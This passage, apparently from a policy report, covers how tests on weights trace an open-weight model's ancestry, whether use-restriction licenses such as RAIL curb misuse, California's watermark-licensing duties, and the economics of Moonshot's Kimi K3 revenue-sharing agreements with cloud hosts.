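The comparison used cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. This similarity is high for any two lists whose numbers are all close to 1. For example, (1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although they vary around 1 in unrelated ways. Subtracting each list's average first reduces the similarity to 0.

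The same correction removed nearly all the similarity between Solar and GLM. *solar vs glm*, an analysis from the accuser's GitHub repository, reports a corrected similarity of about 0.01, compared with about 1.0 for GLM and INTELLECT, which was derived from GLM. The analysis concludes that LayerNorm parameters alone can't settle the question.

A similarity score means little until people know how unrelated models score. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a dispute from July 2025, when an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between parts of Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. People argued about that number for days before anyone compared it with the 0.3 to 0.7 typical of unrelated models. Huawei denied the claim, the analysis disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could repeat it.

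### A test with shuffled neurons

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, showed how to get the baseline from the developer's own model. Their null hypothesis (the assumption the test tries to reject) is that the two models started from separate random weights and so share no ancestor.

The test relies on the order of the hidden units, or neurons, in each layer, which can be changed without changing the model's answers. Ordinary training treats all hidden units alike, so their order comes from the random starting weights, and two independently trained models are unlikely to share it. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but doesn't reorder them, so a derived model keeps the order of the model it came from.

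To use this, the tester measures the distance between the two models' weights, then shuffles the hidden units of the developer's model and measures again. After T shuffles, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (T + 1)

where k is the number of shuffled copies that are at least as close to the suspect as the unshuffled model is.

Consider a layer with four hidden units and one weight per unit. The distance here is the sum of the squared differences.

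| Model | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Distance from the developer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's model | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Suspect A | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.03 |
| Suspect B | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 2.06 |

Four units can be arranged in 24 orders, so the tester can try all 23 alternatives to the original. For suspect A, none matches as closely as the original order, and the best scores only 0.15. So k is 0 and p is 1/24, or about 0.04. An unrelated model would match this well only about once in 24 tries. For suspect B, 12 of the 23 alternatives match at least as closely as the original, so p is 13/24, or about 0.54. The test therefore provides no evidence that B is related.

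A layer in Llama 2 7B has 11,008 such units, too many to try every order, so Zhu and colleagues used 99 random shuffles, which makes 0.01 the lowest possible p-value. Four models derived from Llama 2 all had that p-value, while four unrelated models had p-values between 0.26 and 0.98. Comparing outputs would have misled the testers, because the outputs of Code Llama, which Meta made from Llama 2, were less similar to Llama 2's than those of Amber, an unrelated model.

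A faster version of the test pairs each hidden unit with the most similar one in the other model and checks whether the pairs are in the same order. This gives a p-value without any shuffling, and combining the results from all the layers makes it extremely small. Among 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, the test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁰. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, to Llama 2 70B.

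Shared training data doesn't cause this test to wrongly identify two models as related. Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models on the same data from different random starts, and the faster version of the test gave p-values between 0.64 and 0.82.

Someone who copies a model can defeat the exact test by rearranging the copy's internals without changing its answers. The researchers therefore built a more robust test that compares how the two models' hidden units respond to text. This test has no mathematical guarantee, but its results behaved as p-values should on 141 pairs of unrelated models, and it still detected a copy after the researchers retrained one of the copy's layers from scratch.

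### After fine-tuning, merging and compression

Several 2026 studies tried to make weight comparisons survive the changes that people commonly make to models. Thakur and Khoury multiply certain weight matrices within each layer, subtract a pattern that all trained models of this type share, and compare what remains. As with Solar and GLM, skipping the subtraction makes unrelated models look more alike. The score is close to 1 for related models and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They tested it on small language models of about 30 million parameters:

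| How the second model was made | Average score |
|---|---|
| Quantization | 0.999 |
| Merging in an adapter | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.980 |
| Removing 30 to 70 percent of the weights | 0.937 |
| Training a new model on the first one's outputs | 0.002 |
| Independent training | 0.003 |

Every related pair scored at least 0.855 and every unrelated pair at most 0.004, so the test classified all 45 pairs correctly. On full-size models, Llama 2's chat version scored 0.995 against the base model. Code Llama, which was trained much further, scored only 0.336, but the seven unrelated models with the same architecture all scored below 0.001.

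Other methods are less stable. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that two older ways of comparing weights gave clearly lower scores for some fine-tuned models, while its own fingerprint still scored close to 1 for all of them.

Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that anyone can use on Hugging Face to identify a model's parent. For a typical model with 7 billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes of the weights instead of all 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes. It identified the right parent for all 13 derived models in the main test and made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. The result is good, but the sample is small: a tool that wrongly matched almost 3 percent of unrelated models would still have about a 5 percent chance of making no errors in 107 comparisons.

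The tool can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merge by finding the proportions that best reproduce the merged weights. The creator of Monarch-7B had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 for its three parents, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. This method could reveal a non-commercial model inside a merge with an Apache 2.0 tag. But the user has to list the possible parents, and the proportions are meaningless if the list is wrong.

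Architecture changes are harder for the tool to handle. It found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. Bin Adil and Aamir had expected this and left the model out of the main test. They consider a false accusation worse than a missed copy, and the tool gives no verdict when the evidence is unclear.

### Ancestry is not breach

A positive result shows that two models share an ancestor, but most of these tests don't show which model came first. The suspect model could be a descendant of the developer's model, its ancestor, or another descendant of the same model. Release dates and training records usually show the order, but not always which version someone copied. If DeepSeek's V3-0324 is a further-trained V3, a test would probably link Rakuten's model to both versions. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports a tie when two closely related candidates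 match about equally well.

Using a parent model may be legal even when it is certain that another model came from it. If Moonshot proves that a company's hosted model came from K3, it still needs evidence from outside the weights to show a breach. That evidence must show that the company is a host above the revenue threshold and had neither signed an agreement nor gone through a certified partner. Moonshot doesn't need a provenance test against a host that openly sells "Kimi K3", because the host has already admitted where its model came from.

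The contract checker that the startup unknowingly built on a relicensed model would also test positive, but that result wouldn't create a contract between the startup and the developer. Thakur and Khoury warn that their score is "not a legal determination" and that people could misuse it to support unfounded claims.

In court, a test is most useful against a party that denies using the model at all, as Yiruike did before experts compared its model with Douyin's. A very low p-value makes independent development hard to believe, and that party would then have to produce training records, as Upstage did voluntarily.

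Weight tests can't detect distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's outputs. If the new model starts from random weights, it contains nothing copied from its teacher, and the two are independent under Zhu and colleagues' definition. Comparing weights therefore won't help Tencent enforce its ban on training other models with Hunyuan's outputs. Similar outputs might raise suspicion, but they could also come from shared training data.

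People often distill a model by training an existing one on the teacher model's outputs. A test of the resulting weights then detects the existing model instead of the teacher. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the Alibaba model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs to produce the distilled model. The paper's main measure of shared ancestry was at least 0.999 out of 1, so Alibaba's model is clearly the parent. The distilled model's weights contain no copied part of R1, even though R1 generated the training examples.

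## Do use restrictions prevent misuse?

A provenance test can show that a model was derived from Llama, but it can't show that someone is using the model to write phishing emails. Whether a use is harmful depends on facts outside the weights, such as who receives an email and what it persuades them to do. Even so, developers have attached lists of prohibited uses to many of the best-known open-weight models, including BLOOM, Stable Diffusion, Llama and Gemma.

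### How many models have use restrictions

Danish Contractor, Daniel McDuff and other researchers argued for Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) in a 2022 paper. Open versions typically require anyone who shares the model to pass on the license's list of prohibited uses. BigScience, an international research project, used such a license that year for BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. The uses prohibited by BLOOM's license include spreading verifiably false information and predicting whether someone will commit fraud. Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022 with similar restrictions.

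Other groups have written versions for their own needs. The RAIL Initiative, which publishes several of the licenses, lists one from SIL International for models of indigenous languages. That license is meant to prevent uses that might harm speakers of those languages.

Adoption was fast at first. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, cite a count of Hugging Face model repositories under OpenRAIL, the branch of the RAIL family that allows commercial use. OpenRAIL's share of repositories rose from 0.54 percent in late September 2022 to 9.81 percent at the end of January 2023. Many of these models were probably modified copies of Stable Diffusion, whose license required such copies to keep the restrictions.

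*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined the licenses of 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Almost 650,000 of them had a license. The paper reports use restrictions for 12.1 percent of models and open source licenses for 61.5 percent. These must be shares of the licensed models, because 61.5 percent of all 1.7 million would exceed the number with any license. About 79,000 models therefore had use restrictions, less than 5 percent of the total. This count includes any license with such restrictions, whether or not it had RAIL in its name.

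McDuff and colleagues describe this as continued growth, and the number of restricted models has certainly grown. But they also cite an earlier study in which the share passed 20 percent within 18 months of mid-2022. Unless the two studies counted differently, the share has since fallen. Some developers have switched license types and later switched back. Stable Diffusion moved from a license with use restrictions to an open source license, then back to a RAIL license.

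Chae and colleagues instead examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 106 of them (21.2 percent) referred to an acceptable use policy. For 89 of these models, the policy was part of a custom license such as Llama's. The other 17 were Gemma models, for which Google publishes a separate policy.

The result depends heavily on how the researchers treated Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2 percent of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but the researchers left it out because neither the models' pages nor their licenses mention it. Including it would have raised the share to about 40 percent. Leaving it out seems right, since someone who reads only a Qwen model's page and its Apache 2.0 license would not learn that the policy exists. The license also gives that person broad permission to use the model, with no exception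 for harmful purposes.

The two studies differ mainly in what they sample. In the larger one, a hobbyist's little-used upload counts as much as Llama, while the smaller one covers the most downloaded models. Both rely on the license uploaders stated, so a fine-tuned Llama tagged MIT would look unrestricted in either.

### Do people comply?

Nobody has measured how often people break these terms. McDuff and colleagues write that tools for tracking compliance are "severely lacking". Software companies check open source compliance by scanning code automatically, reviewing it by hand and relying on outsiders to report violations. A scan might show that an insurer's software loads BLOOM, but not whether the insurer uses it to draft letters or to predict which customers will commit fraud.

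McDuff and colleagues suggest a public forum for complaints, modeled on Open Source Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where people already raise license problems. They would combine this with fingerprints in models and watermarks in outputs, so that someone who finds a harmful text or picture could trace it to a model. This might work for fake news, which has to be public to do damage. It wouldn't help with the insurer, because the insurer's customers see only a rejected claim.

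The same researchers run a website that generates RAIL licenses. A developer gets ten mandatory restrictions, chooses from fifteen optional ones, and receives a license with its own identifier and QR code. People made 308 licenses with it in 14 months. Nearly half covered source code, which means many developers wanted to restrict more than the weights. Standard wording and identifiers make it easier to count licensed models, but they don't show how people use those models.

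Requiring users to accept a license doesn't seem to make them pass its terms on. Gorwa and Veale show that people had to accept StarCoder's license and share their contact details before downloading the model. Yet nearly all the StarCoder applications in Jewitt and colleagues' study had dropped that license.

Some violations are public, and sexual images of real people are the clearest example. The Stable Diffusion 2 license prohibits using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Henderson and Lemley report that nearly all open image models have terms that would rule out sexual images made without the subject's consent. People have regularly modified these models to make such images. Gorwa and Veale describe a "plethora" of them made with tools from Civitai, a site where people share image models.

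Public officials, not model developers, brought the legal actions that Henderson and Lemley describe. They included San Francisco's lawsuit over fake nude images and criminal cases over AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The use restrictions may have discouraged some people from making such images, but there is no count of them.

A company that keeps its weights private can at least close a user's account. Supporters of Dean Phillips, a candidate in the 2024 US presidential race, used OpenAI's technology to build a chatbot that talked to voters as Phillips. OpenAI banned the account of the developer who made it, citing its usage policies.

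McDuff and colleagues expect some developers to give up on enforcement and instead train their models to perform badly at forbidden tasks. But people who have the weights can undo that training. Henderson and Lemley cite an experiment in which removing 3 percent of a model's weights disabled its safeguards.

### The Chinese military and Llama

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military tool called ChatBIT on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. They had fine-tuned the model to answer questions on military subjects, and intended the tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Their June 2024 paper describing ChatBIT didn't make clear whether anyone had used it.

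Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama prohibited military uses. Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorized and contrary to this policy. It also played down the importance of a single, outdated model, given how much China was spending on AI.

Meta could do little else. It had no account to close, and suing a Chinese military academy was never realistic. Its policy hadn't stopped the researchers from downloading Llama, modifying it or writing openly about it, and Meta might never have known if they had kept quiet.

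The policy did let Meta disown ChatBIT, though this makes no difference to what the model can do. If Llama had been released under the MIT License, Meta would have had to admit that the researchers were allowed to use it this way. That difference may matter to a company facing questions from Congress.

Days later, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to American defense agencies and their contractors. The ban on military use therefore applied to some countries' armies and not others. Meta could make that exception without a legislature's approval because it had written the rule itself.

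### A singing Xi Jinping

Platforms have enforced use restrictions more effectively than developers have. Hugging Face's content policy lets the company restrict anything that violates "an applicable License", and the company has no fixed list of licenses it will enforce.

In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model called XiJinPing Singing, which apparently let users make recordings of China's leader singing whatever they liked. Someone had built it with SoftVC VITS Singing Voice Conversion, a free project for changing one singer's voice into another's. Hugging Face's staff cited the project's license, which prohibits its use for "religious and political activities".

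It is unclear who wanted the model removed. Hugging Face published the request of 22 August 2023 with parts blacked out. After news sites covered a draft of Gorwa and Veale's paper, Hugging Face revealed more of the request and said the rightsholder had sent it. Gorwa and Veale couldn't establish whether there had been official pressure. Hugging Face also removed a related repository, named after Winnie-the-Pooh, without publishing any request.

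GitHub had received similar requests in 2021 from the Chinese authorities, who argued that programs imitating Xi's voice broke Chinese law. Many of the programs were still available in Europe, which suggests that GitHub refused to remove them worldwide. A platform can easily justify not applying one country's censorship rules elsewhere. The license clause had no geographical limit, so it gave Hugging Face a reason to remove the model for everyone.

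A ban on political activities is also easy to apply selectively. 404 Media reported that Hugging Face had removed singing models of Xi but not of Joe Biden. If the Biden models used the same software, a song mocking Biden would have broken the clause just as clearly. The restriction did get a model removed, but that model was probably meant as satire, which many countries protect.

Platforms can remove a harmful model without relying on its license. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racism, and had it post there more than 30,000 times. He also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, which had no content policy that covered it. The company's chief executive first suggested keeping it online with warnings and fewer ways to try it out, but the staff eventually blocked it completely. A license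 term can make such a decision easier to explain, but so can Hugging Face's own rules, which the company has since made much more detailed.

### Vague terms and careful companies

Kate Downing, a lawyer who writes about open licensing, argued in 2023 that RAIL restrictions are so vague that courts would probably refuse to enforce some of them. Mitchell (2023), in *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?*, replies that American contract law has no rule that makes vague terms unenforceable. Courts can strike down a vague criminal law because people must be able to tell what is illegal. A contract binds only people who accept it, so judges normally work out what an unclear term means, often with a dictionary.

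A court can void a whole contract for being too indefinite, but this rarely happens. Mitchell points out that voiding it would leave the user with no license. That should worry someone who uses copyrighted software, but it is less of a threat to someone who uses weights, because if copyright doesn't cover them, the user may not need a license.

Mitchell's better evidence is how companies behave. The programmer Douglas Crockford released software under a license that said it must be used "for Good, not Evil", a very vague term. By Crockford's account, IBM repeatedly asked for a waiver instead of ignoring the term. Mitchell argues that companies worth suing avoid anything an uncertain rule might prohibit, because finding out what the rule means costs money.

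Henderson and Lemley agree that terms can influence companies that would probably win in court but don't want the expense of a lawsuit. They also cite research that people feel bound by contracts even when the law wouldn't enforce them. These effects are probably the best argument for use restrictions. An engineer asked to build something questionable can point to the license, and a manager may drop the idea rather than pay a lawyer to assess it.

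The companies that take vague terms seriously are mostly not the ones developers worry about. IBM asked for a waiver even though it planned no harm, but someone who makes fake nude pictures of a classmate won't ask for one. Vaguer restrictions burden careful users more, while people who ignore licenses can ignore a precise restriction as easily as a vague one.

It is also unclear who should act when someone breaks the terms. In an earlier post on the RAIL license used by BigScience, Mitchell (2023) imagined a company improving a BigScience model and a stranger using the improved version to harass someone. The license didn't make clear whether BigScience, the company or the victim could sue the stranger, or whether BigScience could sue the company for doing nothing. The victim would have to rely on BigScience or the company choosing to act.

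### Laws instead of licenses

Henderson and Lemley think legislatures, not AI companies, should decide which uses to forbid. Many of the uses that licenses usually forbid are already illegal in many places, including defamation and child abuse images, and lawmakers could ban others, such as fake sexual images of adults. A law applies to everyone, including people who got their copy from someone else or never accepted a license. It also goes through a political process, while a company can write any terms it likes.

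Another problem with leaving enforcement to developers is that they may not care about the violations that harm the public. Henderson and Lemley expect companies to enforce their terms against competitors long before they act on harmful uses. The disputes of 2026 mostly fit this prediction. The arguments over Cursor and Rakuten were about credit for someone else's model, and nobody accused either company of harming the public.

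Some restrictions might do harm if people obeyed them. One OpenRAIL license prohibits using a model to give medical advice or interpret medical results. That could prevent dangerous mistakes, but it would also stop a clinic from using a well-tested model to help read scans. The policy for Llama 3.2 prohibits intentionally removing its safety measures and has no exception for research. A university group would have to break the policy to test how easily people can remove them, and such researchers are much more likely than criminals to obey it.

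The First Amendment prevents American lawmakers from banning some hateful or false speech, and Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that contracts might be able to restrict it. They would like courts to enforce some narrow restrictions for this reason. But they don't want anyone to rely on these restrictions, which they warn can give researchers and policymakers a false sense of security.

### California's licensing duty

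California has relied on license terms. Its AI Transparency Act requires providers of generative AI to put a hidden marker in the images, video and audio their systems make. According to TechInformed, the marker should be extremely hard to remove and, where feasible, should identify the provider, the system and the time of creation. Because providers may license their systems to others, the Act also regulates those licenses.

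The text that Orrick, a law firm, reproduces sets out three duties:

- The provider must require licensees by contract to keep the system capable of adding the marker.
- A provider that knows a licensee has modified the system so that it can't add the marker must revoke the license within 96 hours of discovering this.
- The licensee must then stop using the system.

Lawmakers postponed the Act's start date from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, providers face a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

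An amendment, SB 1000, changed the Act again within weeks. It became law on 30 September and took effect immediately, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The Act had applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users, but it now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public in California can use. SB 1000 also rewrote the obligations on licensees, so the 96-hour rule may no longer apply in its August form.

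That rule fits open-weight models badly. The MIT License doesn't require licensees to keep a marker, so a developer who released an image model under it would apparently have broken the Act from the first day. A developer could easily add that requirement, but the duty to revoke began only when the provider knew about a modification, and developers usually can't see what people do with downloaded weights. Because the duty depended on knowledge, the rule even gave developers a reason not to look. Henderson and Lemley call the Act's approach "best-effort" and say it provides very little incentive to comply.

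Suppose a hobbyist downloads an image model, removes the marker and posts the modified weights, and 10,000 people download them. The developer finds out and revokes the hobbyist's license within four days. The Act itself then requires the hobbyist to stop using the model, whether or not copyright covers the weights. But the 10,000 copies still work, because revoking a license doesn't delete or disable a file. The people who downloaded them may never have agreed to the developer's license, and the developer probably doesn't know who they are.

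Revocation would work better against a company that sells a photo app built on the model. The developer could find the company, which would have customers and a reputation to lose if it openly broke state law. The company could also switch to another model, so the developer would have to watch for unmarked copies of its own model under a new name.

If the developer's program adds the marker after the model has produced a picture, a user can get unmarked pictures by loading the same weights into another program. This probably counts as modifying the system, even though the weights are unchanged. A developer could instead train the model itself to produce the marker, but someone with the weights could try to retrain it not to.

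California also regulates the sites that distribute these systems. A 2025 amendment defines a hosting platform as any site that lets Californians download a system's source code or weights, whether or not it charges for them (Mayer Brown, 2025). This clearly includes Hugging Face. From 1 January 2027, such a site must not knowingly offer a system that fails to add the required markers. A site that learned about the hobbyist's version would have to stop offering it in California, whatever its license, but people who had already downloaded it would still have their copies.

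## What do restrictions gain and cost the developer?

The commercial terms in weight licenses target companies that are much easier to find than the people who misuse a model. A cloud company that sells Kimi K3 advertises it by name, publishes its accounts and will probably want Moonshot's next model too. It may therefore agree to pay even if a court would never have forced it to.

### The Kimi K3 agreements

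Moonshot launched K3 in mid-July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, under the license that requires large hosts to sign an agreement. By then, at least one company had signed a revenue-sharing deal with Moonshot. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT services company, disclosed its deal to the Hong Kong stock exchange on 20 July, Huxiu reports. According to Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, the deal covers income from the tokens that Kimi models generate and other income from the partnership.

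K3's weights weren't public yet when Chinasoft signed, so it needed Moonshot's cooperation to sell K3 at all. The license therefore can't have been Chinasoft's only reason to sign.

DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, began selling K3 on the day the weights came out. Its chief executive, Paddy Srinivasan, confirmed to Reuters that the company had a commercial agreement with Moonshot but didn't give the terms. Reuters' sources said that Moonshot was asking for as much as 30 percent of revenue in some agreements. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT points out that neither Chinasoft nor DigitalOcean has disclosed its percentage.

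Much larger companies then began negotiating. The Jerusalem Post's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon* carries a Reuters report of 26 August that Moonshot wanted up to 30 percent of what the three companies would earn from K3 on their cloud platforms. Reuters cited three unnamed people, who said that the talks were at an early stage and might fail, and that some smaller cloud companies had already signed similar agreements.

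None of the three large companies seems to have announced a deal by early December 2026. Moonshot has since replaced the model they were discussing with K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October, publishing the weights on 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) mentions that Huawei's systems support the new model but reports no agreement with an American cloud company.

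The threat of a US trade blacklist, rather than the license, may be holding up the talks. In July the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he might blacklist Moonshot, which gives cloud companies good reason to wait before signing a long contract with it. American officials accuse Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable model to build K3 and of acquiring Nvidia chips illegally. Moonshot attributes K3's performance to its own changes to the architecture.

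Moonshot could gain large sums. In a hypothetical from Wallstreetcn, cloud companies outside China sell $1 billion of Kimi services in a year, and a 30 percent share comes to $300 million. That is about equal to Moonshot's annualized revenue in June, according to *在K3爆火之际，来聊聊Kimi的商业化前景* (李, 2026). But nobody has reported sales on that scale, and Huxiu concluded in late August that no company's accounts yet showed significant income from the new licenses.

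Few hosts are big enough to owe anything. SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of model access, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025. Huxiu expects that in China the thresholds will mainly affect the cloud businesses of companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu.

### Permission or help?

Srinivasan said DigitalOcean pays for help running the model efficiently and for early access to the next one, which would mean it is paying more for services than for permission to use the model. He called the arrangement a proven "freemium" approach, in which the basic product is free and customers pay for extras.

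The help is worth paying for because K3 is so large that a host has to choose suitable hardware, adapt its software and check its results against Moonshot's. In *Under the Hood*, Dieu and Murthy (2026) describe the work several DigitalOcean teams did to get K3 running well on the first day, and thank Moonshot, Nvidia, AMD and others for their help. Another host, Modal, worked with Moonshot to support K3 from the first day. A company that starts work only when the weights appear will miss the days when interest is highest.

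Moonshot can charge for early access without a license by holding back the weights. It published K3's weights about ten days after launching the model, and K3.1 Pro's after twelve days. Together AI, another American host, has an agreement that also covers Moonshot's future open-weight models. If Together AI had ignored K3's terms, it could hardly have expected Moonshot's help with the next model.

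Still, DigitalOcean is far above K3's $20 million threshold, so it needed an agreement anyway. Without the license, it could have turned down the help and hosted the model without paying Moonshot. The license probably raised the price Moonshot could ask, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

K3's license may have affected how Microsoft offers the model. In June, Microsoft offered an earlier Kimi model as "Direct from Azure", a label for models that Microsoft manages without a third party, according to its *Kimi-K2.7-Code* (2026). K3 reached Microsoft's platform at the end of July through Fireworks AI, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). K3's exemption for certified partners would make this route attractive, but Fireworks may simply have been ready sooner.

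Kimi K3's absence from Amazon's platform may not be due to its license. *Open-Weight Frontier Models on AWS* (2026) found that on 12 August Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models on customers' behalf, offered Kimi K2.5 but not K3. It also lacked DeepSeek's V4 models, which had been out since April, even though V4-Pro's MIT License let Amazon host it without asking permission. Amazon is evidently slow to add new models, and K3's weights had been public for only 16 days.

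Amazon's customers could already run K3 themselves on servers they rent from Amazon. K3's license exempts internal use, so a retailer could do this without an agreement, and Amazon would not have to share the rent with Moonshot. Few customers will want to manage such a large model, though.

Prices might show whether hosts treat K3 as free. Companies with different costs normally charge different prices for the same open-weight model. Wallstreetcn found that Together and Modal charged roughly what Moonshot did, $15 per million output tokens, while DigitalOcean and some others charged slightly less. A host that owes Moonshot 30 percent keeps $10.50 of that $15, so it has little room to cut prices. The similar prices are consistent with hosts paying that fee, but hosts may also have copied Moonshot's price because demand was strong enough for them to charge it. Wallstreetcn found no evidence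 that Moonshot sets its partners' prices.

### Counting the tokens

Even a signed agreement is hard to enforce if Moonshot can't see how much K3 a host sells. Reuters reports that Moonshot and the large cloud companies have not agreed on how to split the revenue, what data Moonshot may see, or how to audit token counts.

Wallstreetcn explains why the revenue is harder to calculate at Amazon or Microsoft than at Together, which sells mostly by the token. Large customers sign yearly contracts with discounts, reserved computing and many products in one bundle. Suppose a retailer buys services from Microsoft with a list price of $40 million and pays $30 million after a discount. Its use of K3 would have cost $4 million at list price. Moonshot's 30 percent share then depends on the accounting:

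| How Microsoft counts the K3 revenue | K3 revenue | Moonshot's share |
|---|---|---|
| At list price | $4 million | $1.2 million |
| With the discount spread evenly over all products | $3 million | $900,000 |
| With half off K3 and smaller discounts elsewhere | $2 million | $600,000 |

All three methods are defensible, and Microsoft would prefer the last. Moonshot could avoid the problem by charging a fixed fee per token, but it would still have to trust Microsoft's count or inspect Microsoft's records. Those records show which companies use K3 and how heavily, which Microsoft's customers expect it to keep private. An independent auditor who reported only the totals might satisfy both sides.

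Huxiu compares the new licenses to the one for Unreal Engine, a program for making video games that developers use for free until a game's earnings pass a set amount. But game studios know the royalty rate in advance and can usually see what each game has earned. K3's license doesn't give hosts a rate or a way to calculate the revenue.

### Why companies comply anyway

A host can weigh an agreement against ignoring the license. Paying makes sense if

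sR ≤ V + E

where R is its yearly revenue from K3, s is Moonshot's share, V is the value of Moonshot's help and early access, and E is what the host can expect to lose by not complying.

Suppose the host earns $20 million from K3 and Moonshot asks for 30 percent, or $6 million. The host's lawyers think Moonshot has a 40 percent chance of winning the unpaid fee in court. The host's expected loss from not paying is $2.4 million, so it should pay only if Moonshot's help is worth at least the other $3.6 million. If a court can award no more than the fee, the threat of a lawsuit alone justifies the full payment only if Moonshot is certain to win.

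But E includes more than damages. The host would have to pay lawyers even if it won. If copyright turned out to cover weights, a judge could order the host to stop selling K3, and the host would have to move its customers to another model quickly. Some customers might also leave before a judge ruled.

Companies that buy AI services check the license terms. Cooley advises them to confirm that the license allows what they plan to do, trace the licensing history of any modified weights, and prepare for the terms to change. A bank may ask a host to promise in writing that it has the right to sell K3, and to cover the bank's losses if it doesn't. A host that had ignored Moonshot's terms would have to explain to every such customer why copyright probably doesn't protect weights, which could make K3 harder to sell.

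AWS's *Kimi K2.5*, a documentation page for Bedrock, links to the model's license terms and adds that access through Bedrock counts as access through a "Certified Inference Partner". The note seems intended to settle the matter for a customer's lawyer, who would otherwise have to work out whether the company is a host or has to display a label. It also suggests that Amazon has some understanding with Moonshot about K2.5, but the page doesn't give the terms of one or mention K3.

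Investors make similar checks. A startup that raises money or sells itself usually has to list the outside software and models it depends on and promise that it isn't violating their licenses. An unresolved dispute with Moonshot could delay the deal or lower the price, even if the startup would eventually win. Public companies also have to tell investors about serious legal risks.

These pressures work best on companies that rely on trust and expect to stay in business for years. They do little against a host that hides which model it runs. They also weaken as the fee grows. A company that earned $500 million a year from K3 would owe $150 million, and it could instead spend that money on lawyers to contest the fee or on engineers to replace Moonshot's help.

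### Losing users to permissive models

A restriction can drive users to another model, though people will tolerate a stricter license for a clearly better one. K3's license doesn't seem to have put many people off at first. Dieu and Murthy reported that within days the model had the second-highest number of likes on Hugging Face. By late August, more than ten companies were selling access to it.

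Such a lead doesn't last long. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that by October DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 57 percent on a cybersecurity index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 41 percent for K3. K3.1 Pro put Moonshot ahead again with 64 percent, but Moonshot also cut its price by a third. Wallstreetcn expects 30 percent to be the most a developer can ask while its model is ahead, and doesn't expect that rate to last.

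Moonshot's prices were also already high. In July, Fortune (2026) listed K3 at $15 per million output tokens, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 at $4.40 and DeepSeek V4 at $0.87. DeepSeek has since raised its prices, but a host can still run V4-Pro without owing anyone a share. Tencent, whose Hunyuan license was among the strictest, released a preview of its Hy4 model under Apache 2.0, according to Wallstreetcn.

Zhipu has moved slightly in the other direction. After a year of releasing its flagships under the MIT License, it put GLM-5.3 under its own license. A company that hosts models must pass a security review by Zhipu before using GLM-5.3 commercially if it and its affiliates have more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months. Wallstreetcn reads this as a safety measure rather than a way to charge hosts. Zhipu loses few users because hardly any companies are that large, and those companies have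 the resources for a review.

After users complained about M2.7's ban on commercial use, MiniMax replaced it with a revenue threshold in M3's license. Huxiu reports that the mood among users improved.

MiniMax probably had other reasons for the change besides the complaints. A ban on all commercial use meant that every small startup had to write to MiniMax before launching a product, while models of similar quality were available under the MIT License. Most of those startups would never have paid much, and the new threshold still lets MiniMax charge the few that succeed. MiniMax also depends less than Moonshot on selling model access. By 李's figures, about two thirds of its $79 million revenue in 2025 came from its own apps, such as the role-playing app Talkie, so it had less to lose from letting others host its models.

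### Nvidia and OpenMDW

Nvidia has given up much more control than MiniMax. Its 2023 license for Prismer allowed only research and evaluation. In May 2026 it announced that it would release future models in the Nemotron (language models and agents), Cosmos (simulation), Isaac GR00T (robots) and Ising (quantum computing) families under OpenMDW, the Linux Foundation's permissive license. Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, so it benefits when people run its models, whoever hosts them.

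OpenMDW (2026), the project behind the license, counted 48 releases under it from 12 publishers by the end of August. Nvidia accounted for 30 of them. The project has an interest in a high number, but its method was fairly strict. It counted all the file formats of one model as a single release, left out copies by other users, and didn't include older Nvidia models just because they belong to the same families as models it counted.

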